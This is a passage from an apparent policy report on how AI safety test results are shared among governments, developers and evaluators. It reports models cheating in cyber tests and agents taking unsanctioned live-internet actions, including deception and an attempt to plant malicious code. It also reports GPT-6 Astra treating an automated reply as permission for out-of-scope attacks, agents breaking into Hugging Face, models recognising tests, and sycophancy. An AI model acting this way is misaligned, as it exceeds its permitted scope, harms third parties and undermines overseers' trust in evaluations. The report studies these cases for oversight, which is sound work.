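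Companies left out of the White House's industry briefing knew less. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that day that they might have to decide whether to join without having seen the terms. It also reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported an exemption for open models. Outsiders can test an open model themselves once they can download it, so a pool loses less by exempting it than by exempting a closed model. But the government may still have no evidence on an open model before its release.

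Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered in September that the company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process productive. Without such a statement, a rival can't tell whether the government tested a newly released model, let alone whether testers raised concerns. The rival might assume that the model was tested and that the result was reassuring. If several developers made that assumption about one another's models, the secrecy could help start a release cascade.

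### What the lawsuit brought out

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). On 1 September, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the group wanted a court to order disclosure of the unclassified material by the end of the month.

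The first release came quickly, but its 132 pages were almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed little beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration still refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

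The refusal, dated 30 October, came with an index of what the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes 30 records totalling 60 pages:

| Records withheld | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

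The government claimed exemptions for national security, confidential commercial information and privileged discussions, among other things. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on those claims in the documents it reviewed.

The 28 messages are the best evidence of what the government sends back to developers. The first predates the finished framework by five weeks, so the agencies were apparently clearing partners before settling the written rules. According to the index, the messages cover who may use a model and contain no test findings.

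This does not rule out the agencies sending test results. Protect Democracy's narrowed request covered the framework's text, the clearinghouse's terms, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority. It did not cover model assessments, so a complete answer could leave out hundreds of them.

The government has withheld the names on the partner lists, which it says it derived from developers' confidential customer lists. If one developer were on another's list, it could try the rival's model before the public did and learn something about the model's abilities. But it wouldn't necessarily learn what government testers had found with the safeguards removed.

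### Did the testing centre stop publishing?

CAISI used to publish assessments of models' capabilities and relative performance, and as a civilian agency it could share findings with outside researchers. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing model assessments while the administration implemented the new order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, attributes this account to people familiar with the matter. White House officials also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the three new agreements, but testing continued internally.

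The loss of CAISI's public reports probably hurt pooling more than one would expect from their number. A public comparison of models reaches every developer, including companies with no testing agreement, and lets outsiders check whether the government's comparison is fair. The reports would have been a poor substitute for confidential warnings before a release, but no comparable replacement for the reports is known.

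Developers seem to value the centre's work. OpenAI asked the administration to give the centre more resources and responsibilities, and an OpenAI executive praised its ability to run sophisticated tests. This suggests OpenAI learns something useful from the tests, although it may also prefer a civilian tester it knows to a process run by the NSA.

The centre has had little stability in 2026. A former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher was director for four days in April. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. By November the centre had become CAISSI and had an annual allocation of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials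 to report informally to one of the White House's offices. Critics fear political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

Either could affect its usefulness as an aggregator. A chief executive might take a warning from the White House more seriously than one from a small technical office. But a company would have less reason to believe a reassuring result if it suspected that officials wanted the model released.

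The same story reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. But on 24 November NIST announced a draft CAISSI document, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February. Uplift is how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it.

The November draft is compatible with the ban if the ban covers findings about particular models, as the Wall Street Journal described it in June, because the draft is about how to do a kind of test. CAISI had published similar guidance in January, before the ban, in a draft on automated benchmarks. That draft advised evaluators to document what they were trying to measure and how they would use the results, according to *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026). So the centre still publishes guidance, but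 the November draft is not evidence that it has resumed publishing model assessments.

Guidance of this kind could help with pooling by giving companies a common method, which would make their results easier to compare if they followed it. An aggregator can't simply average the results if one company measures uplift with untrained volunteers and another with chemistry graduates. But a common method could also lead all the companies to make the same mistake, and the guidance wouldn't tell any developer what its rivals had found.

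The DualChem chemistry test, which Scale AI published in October, came closer to a shared finding. The roughly 30 models readily answered questions that they recognised as risky, and they had other weaknesses in common. They answered about half the questions accurately, and the best managed about 67%. Researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship, FedScoop reports. Any developer could use that finding to check its own model. Scale kept the questions private so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. But Scale is a private company, and FedScoop doesn't indicate that any of the models were unreleased.

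### The accord and the new task force

Six companies signed the White House Accord in late September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation, built on internal controls and outside audits. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the companies promised to work to prevent their tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

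The audits could produce new evidence about control failures, which a cyber-capability benchmark may miss. However, each company's auditor reports to that company's board, and as of early November the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor the commitments, according to ABC News. The accord and the testing agreements also cover different companies. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but weren't in CAISI's May announcement, while Microsoft has a testing agreement but didn't sign the accord. An aggregator that relied on only one of these arrangements would miss a major company.

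The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, might eventually bring these channels together. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, and it reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It is therefore senior enough to ask several agencies for their findings, but Trump's announcement did not mention combining test results or returning them to developers.

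### Does anything reach the other developers?

The programme clearly collects private evidence, but it is less certain whether anyone combines it. CAISI's old reports compared models with one another, and a classified benchmark would make further comparisons easy. But to pool the evidence, someone would have to go beyond comparing scores and work out which dangers the models share and how much confidence the combined results justify.

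Even less is public about what developers receive:

| Who might learn from a test | What the public record shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | Access to unreleased models, often with fewer safeguards; some tests involve several agencies | Whether anyone combines the findings across developers |
| The developer whose model it is | The agreements aim to improve its products; messages name its cleared partners | How much of the result it sees, especially if classified |
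| Rival developers | No documented case of receiving findings from another's unreleased model | Whether an agency has told any of them privately |
| The public | Reported halt to model assessments since June; guidance on methods continues | What the tests found, and often whether one took place |

The May announcement, the executive order, the press accounts and the index from the lawsuit contain no evidence of one developer receiving findings derived from another's unreleased model. That doesn't rule out such sharing, because an agency could brief a few cleared employees at each company without leaving a public trace, and the order's wording seems to permit this.

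Some knowledge may also pass between companies without anyone deciding to share it. Suppose CAISI's testers discover that a particular kind of request gets past one model's safeguards. They would naturally try it on the next company's model. If it worked there too, the second company would hear about the weakness in its own model, but not that the idea came from testing a rival's or that both models shared the weakness. By then, the first company might already have released its model. It is hard to see how a competent tester could entirely avoid this limited form of pooling.

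The five-developer example shows roughly how much it matters whether developers see the combined results. Suppose the government tests each model with a test that is right 85% of the time, instead of the 70% assumed before, and each developer relies on the government's result. As before, all the danger is common, the errors are independent and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. If each developer sees only its own result and watches what the others do, the chance that at least one releases a dangerous technology is 21%, about half the earlier 40.5%. If all five see the combined results before anyone releases, and follow the majority, the chance falls to 3%.

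The second figure is too optimistic for a real government programme, because one body using the same test on every model would tend to repeat its errors. A 30-day window also gives the agencies little chance to compare two models unless both arrive at about the same time, and the first developer may already have released its model before the second model reaches the testers. Even so, accurate testing alone would leave much of the benefit of pooling unused.

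Developers could clear up some of the uncertainty without revealing anyone's secrets. A system card could state whether government testers had told the company about risks in other developers' models, and whether they did so before the release decision. If several companies reported that testers had never told them about such risks, that would be evidence that testers aren't sharing the information, rather than sharing it privately.

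## What does the UK AI Security Institute learn by testing rival developers' models?

UK AISI publishes more about individual models than its American counterpart now does. It has run the same tests on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and published the scores by model name, so outsiders can see some of what it learns from testing rival developers' models.

### Access and publication

The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Their public summaries mostly list topics. According to UK AISI, a May 2026 partnership with Microsoft covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, along with research on making society more resilient. Google DeepMind has a memorandum of understanding with the institute on research. The summaries don't cover how early a developer should hand over a model, or whether the institute may tell one company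 what it found in another's model.

UK AISI acknowledged in 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The institute has since tested the monitors that frontier companies use internally to catch misbehaving agents. It can also turn off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking.

The institute publishes some of its findings and gives others only to the developer or to the rest of government. According to techUK (2024), it planned to keep its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and to publish selected results without proprietary or security-sensitive material. It reports weak safeguards to the company that can fix them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the two bodies with joint tests of the company's safeguards against biological misuse and with rapid feedback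 on vulnerabilities.

By December 2025, the institute had tested more than 30 models. Until then, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. That description does not make clear whether any company saw a rival's results or only its own.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, saw the institute's latest hacking results before it published them in December 2026, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. He also asked the institute to publish a briefing letter he had received on the growing risks, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports. So ministers have at least some say in what the institute publishes and when.

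### One simulated attack, two companies' models

The institute's best-known comparison uses "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The simulated network has no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

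In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 attempts in its first evaluation. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The newer version also became the first model to finish the institute's other simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts.

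These results are better evidence that the two models share a capability than that one is ahead of the other. If the nine successes in May had been distributed at random among the 20 attempts, the models would have differed by three or more successes about 37% of the time. The order is also reversed on the institute's hardest set of shorter hacking tasks, where Digital Watch reports an average pass rate of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

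The shared capability matters for release decisions. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic could learn from its own tests how dangerous the model was, but not whether a competitor had an unreleased model of similar ability. The institute could learn that as soon as it had tested both models. If a competitor did have such a model, holding back Mythos Preview would protect the world for less time.

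The May results also show how quickly a finding can go out of date. Mythos Preview's results improved without a change of name, so within weeks a rival relying on the April figures would have underestimated the model.

### From a shared tendency to a new test

The institute also compares how models behave. In July 2026 it counted how often they cheated in its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the institute counts a model as cheating if it pursues the task's goal by doing something that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task's scope. All five models cheated, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Their rates ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%, averaging 11%, and all three OpenAI models cheated more often than either Anthropic model.

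This risk looks mostly shared across developers, with a smaller part that depends on the company. As with DualChem, the tests themselves could be part of the cause, in this case if they contain tempting shortcuts. Comparing more models on the same tests wouldn't show whether they are.

A week after publishing those results, the institute discovered a more serious version of the problem in its own testing. It had run seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. The worst involved deception and an attempt to get malicious code into public software. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the attempts failed and the investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

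Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. On these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and some later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Some of the instructions also contained a mistake that led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within the rules. If one model received more of those faulty instructions than another, the comparison would be biased against it.

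The finding that two companies' models did this at all is more certain, and both companies learned of it. OpenAI published an account of its model's two actions and attributed the other actions to "another lab", though the institute had named Anthropic. Anthropic plans to assess the Mythos 5 transcripts itself, according to its *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*.

In September, the institute reported on a test of similar behaviour in a simulation, again with the cyber classifiers off. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on out-of-scope software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that as approval,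 even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. It still occasionally completed an attack after the testers rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer.

| Model | Cheated in cyber tests (July) | Runs with unsanctioned internet actions (August) | Completed an out-of-scope attack in simulation (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | – | 0% |
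| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 1 of 35 | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 9 of 43 | – |

The September test is probably the best public example of one company's evidence helping to examine another's model. Most of the July actions came from an Anthropic model. Two months later, the institute reported that the same kind of behaviour had become more common with each of three OpenAI models. The institute concluded that information from prior incidents is valuable for assessing models, so the July incident probably helped shape the test. It also warned that this approach won't find failures that no earlier model has shown. The September comparison covers only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's newer models have changed in the same way.

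### Trends across many models

The institute can estimate trends using models from across the field, while a developer that tests only its own models has few data points. The institute estimates how long each of its shorter hacking tasks would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. It did not publish that figure until May, when it also reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both substantially exceeded the trend.

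The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so it doesn't depend on one company's unusual result. METR, a research non-profit, tests models on software tasks instead, and its data give a doubling time of 4.2 months. This agreement is useful because METR's tasks probably don't share all the faults of the institute's tasks.

The institute also found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A developer deciding how long to restrict a dangerous capability would want to know roughly how soon anyone could download a model that has it.

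However, models can master a test before the institute has enough results to show a trend. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of the longest tasks, so those tasks can't show how much better its successor is. The institute built Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it, but the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. These results show a large jump between model generations but can't rank the models that passed. The institute's experts had expected to use the test for several months, according to TRT Haber.

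The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, combines two years of tests across cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and other fields. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the results as aggregated, which gives individual companies some anonymity. The institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection against misuse varied substantially between developers. In one comparison of model generations, the time its experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

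A company that privately knows its own score could use such a report to see roughly where it stands. It could learn that its safeguards are unusually weak without learning which companies do better. But a periodic report will usually arrive too late for a particular release. The institute also does not always keep models anonymous, and its posts on cheating and on the July incident name them.

### Missing models and late results

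Voluntary access leaves gaps in these comparisons. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic released the model to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to the institute first, although it had given similar US organisations access. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days later, but without access to Mythos 5.1 it could not compare the two leading rivals just before they launched.

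The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. The gap therefore doesn't suggest that the model was unusually dangerous, but it does show that a British body pooling safety evidence could lose a major contributor for reasons unrelated to safety. In November a House of Commons committee listed the lack of legal powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. It called for a new regulator, separate from the institute, with power to require independent checks of developers' safety claims, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

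Even when developers cooperate, outside testers have little time with a model before its release. They may get more than 20 working days or less than a week. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. Testers can do many runs at once, but they may not have time to start again if they find a mistake. In the Zero Energy test, a fault in the network's set-up gave the models an easier starting position than the institute had intended.

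The institute often publishes results at or after a model's release. Its first Mythos Preview findings appeared six days after Anthropic announced the model. It published results on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour more than three weeks after release, and on GPT-6.2 Astra's about two weeks after. OpenAI may well have heard the findings earlier, but rivals relying on publication couldn't have used them before the models launched.

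Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The institute called this the main limitation of its September simulation, since GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings weren't real. In an earlier experiment, an AI agent in one of the institute's closed test environments worked out the institute's name despite measures to prevent it. If every company's models learn to recognise the same tester, that tester will tend to make the same errors about all of them.

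### Do confidential findings cross borders?

UK AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government testing bodies from several countries. In July 2025, members took part in a joint exercise on testing AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. A July 2026 meeting in Seoul covered best practice and open questions in measurement. This work helps countries produce comparable results, but the institute mentions no exchange of developers' confidential findings in its summaries of the work.

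Britain and the United States have shared more with each other. Their institutes agreed in 2024 to test models together and share access to them, according to UK AISI. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, so each almost certainly saw some of the other's findings. In July 2026 they also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed US models. That comparison required results from several companies, though the institutes may have used published scores.

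The arrangement looked less secure by September. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The Business Times reported that the US later reversed course on the request.

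## What safety evidence do developers already share with one another?

Developers already share some safety evidence directly, without going through a government tester. Since March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have had a formal agreement to share some kinds of safety information, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. Most of the publicly known sharing concerns attacks on models or models that have already been released.

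### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

All of the FMF's member companies signed the agreement, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in what a model learns from.
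- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share who might be attacking and how.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or operating autonomously.

The FMF spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. It also practised sharing material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the FMF helped notify researchers at the other companies. Under the agreement, members exchange information confidentially and keep it within the membership.

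The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had shared information of all three kinds, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A collection of jailbreaks is useful before a release because a company can try a rival's whole collection on its own unreleased model without telling anyone the results.

The FMF has also used the shared information to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. Of its publicly documented work, this is the closest to pooling, because members contribute what they know and get better tests in return.

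### Does the agreement cover unreleased models?

The published description of "capabilities of concern" neither mentions nor excludes unreleased models. The developer from the toxin example could probably use the agreement to tell the other five members what its model did two weeks before launch. Because the agreement is voluntary, it seems the developer could also share something much vaguer, such as that models are getting better at toxin chemistry, or say nothing.

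Outsiders can't tell which of these is typical. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) doesn't say how many exchanges took place or when, or whether any company changed or delayed a release because of what it heard. None of its examples of shared material is a finding about what a particular model can do. The FMF could clear up much of this without exposing any company if it published a yearly count of exchanges in each category and said how many involved models not yet released at the time.

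Elon Musk's xAI was not among the six FMF members that the group's executive director listed for a US House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). But xAI has a testing agreement with CAISI, so the government may hold evidence about xAI's models that the FMF's channel lacks. Smaller developers are also outside the FMF. The FMF said in February that it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, but there is no public sign yet of who has joined.

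### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's API, the interface programmers use to build a model into their software. Each relaxed some of its external filters that would otherwise have blocked the tests. The models still refused requests they had been trained to refuse, so the companies had weaker access than government testers often get.

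*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's side of the exercise. In the most laborious test, a version of Claude invented difficult situations and played the user in long conversations with each model. Another Claude model then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. Overall, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as recipes for improvised bombs. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

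OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but generally resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made up more.

Comparisons like these help a company distinguish risks common to many models from risks specific to a few. Sycophancy appeared in both companies' models, which suggests that it comes from training methods the industry shares. Two of OpenAI's models helped with harmful requests much more readily than the others, so OpenAI had reason to look for a cause in its own training.

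The scores would still have been hard to pool. Neither company attempted an exact comparison. Anthropic left out o3-pro because its tools didn't work with that model's API, and it couldn't use any test that required reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI built one test set from attacks its testers had found on particular models and replayed them on others, so the set could easily miss weaknesses specific to Claude. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes, so an aggregator with only the raw scores would have recorded a difference between the companies that came from grading errors.

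### Why testing only released models limits pooling

All six models were already in public use when the companies tested them, so the results came too late to affect the decisions to release them. Bowman and colleagues were somewhat reassured that the models had been in use for a while, since further major surprises seemed unlikely. A developer deciding whether to release a new model has no record of public use to rely on.

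The findings could still have helped with the next model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, about three weeks before the two reports came out. The companies had exchanged results before publishing, so OpenAI may have seen some of Anthropic's findings in time. But OpenAI credits GPT-5's improved handling of harmful requests partly to its own new training method, and says Anthropic's findings broadly matched its existing priorities.

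In the five-developer example, sharing each result only at the time of the release decision lost much of the benefit of pooling. Testing after release produces evidence even later. It is most useful when the next generation of models has the same faults as the last one, and it can't reveal a danger that first appears in the new generation.

Sharing tests partly avoids this problem. Anthropic has published materials from some of its evaluations, which a rival can run privately on a model no outsider has seen. The rival learns where another company thought to look for problems, and neither has to disclose a result. The rival also gets a different kind of test from its own, which is why OpenAI found Anthropic's more unusual scenarios valuable.

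In September 2026, Musk proposed that competing companies test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). That would make the evidence available before release, but it would also give a competitor an early look at the product. The competitor could also save the model's answers and train its own model on them.

### Sharing information about model copying

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It is common and often legitimate, but companies also use it to copy a rival's model in breach of the rival's terms of service. Meserole warned the subcommittee that such copying transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases its model openly, anyone can use those capabilities without the original developer's filters.

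In April 2026, leading American developers shared information about attempts to copy their models. It is easy to see why they would share this before evidence that their own products are dangerous. Someone who copies one company's model has probably tried to copy the others too, so a company that reports suspicious accounts helps its rivals block the same people and can expect the same help in return. The company also appears as the victim of someone outside the group.

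When a company reports a dangerous ability in its own unreleased model, however, its rivals get most of the benefit, while the company risks delay, bad publicity and a lawsuit. Rivals might even learn from the warning how capable the company's next product will be.

Jailbreaks complicate this explanation, because FMF members share them even though a jailbreak is evidence against a company's own product. But a jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and an outsider has to exploit it. Developers therefore seem willing to share embarrassing evidence when several companies have the same weakness and exploiting it takes an outside attacker. If so, they will be slowest to share evidence of models misbehaving without any attacker, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

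### The proposed standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held working-group meetings about a safety standards body since July 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports. OpenAI confirmed the work on a standards body three days later. Anthropic had proposed a limited antitrust waiver for such cooperation, but OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three companies didn't need one, Business Today reports.

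Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the planned body, whose name is tentative, is modeled on FINRA, the private organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. How it would enforce any of this is unclear.

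According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the working group is still debating whether the new body should do any testing itself. Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models and want to supplement its tests. Shared standards alone would leave each company's evidence where it is now, but if the body ran those additional tests, it would see unreleased models from at least three of the leading developers and could pool their safety evidence.

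The body may also start with a narrower membership than the FMF. 李 reports that the group doesn't expect to include Meta and many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry worry that the body could become a barrier to competitors. There is no sign yet that it has launched.

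The six signatories of the White House Accord, which include xAI and Nvidia, also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. That wording covers safety practices in general and doesn't commit anyone to share test results.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators can see evidence that the mutual tests and most pre-release tests miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that a company uses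 internally long before releasing them.

In October, Anthropic began giving this kind of access to the non-profit METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company instead wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly.

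OpenAI's November agreements are with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is due to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised, because each assessor gets only some of the internal resources OpenAI's researchers use.

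METR would then be working inside two direct rivals, and pooling could begin there. It has already done something similar on a larger scale. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published one report on the industry after each company had approved what private information it could disclose. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments of themselves, but couldn't have made them hard to shut down.

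This is the clearest public case of an outside body combining private evidence from several developers and returning a conclusion to all of them. The companies had no right to approve the industry report, but any of them could have left the pilot silently before approving disclosures, and the company with the worst results would have had the strongest reason to leave. METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies, partly to preserve its relationships with them. Pooled evidence can still support a warning about a common risk without ranking the companies.

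The various arrangements cover different companies:

| Company | FMF member | Planning the standards body | Signed the accord | Named in METR's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nvidia, xAI | No | No | Yes | No |

### What an evaluator could carry between companies

If METR found that a certain kind of training reward taught one company's agents to hide failed work, it could check for the same problem at another company, as a government tester could. To do so, METR would need contracts that let its staff reuse methods and general knowledge.

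Telling the second company that the problem had occurred elsewhere would be more useful, but the first company would have to let METR share conclusions drawn from confidential material. If METR had only two such clients, leaving out the first company's name wouldn't hide much, since the second could guess it. With four or five clients, a general warning would reveal less.

The warning would also have to arrive in time to affect the release decision. METR published its industry report in May, about two months after its assessment period ended, and designed the exercise to run periodically rather than around release dates. An evaluator could help with a particular launch only if its terms let it warn the developer privately before publishing, ideally by telling the people who decide on the release. The terms that METR and Anthropic have made public mostly cover what METR may publish and don't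 mention warning a rival privately.

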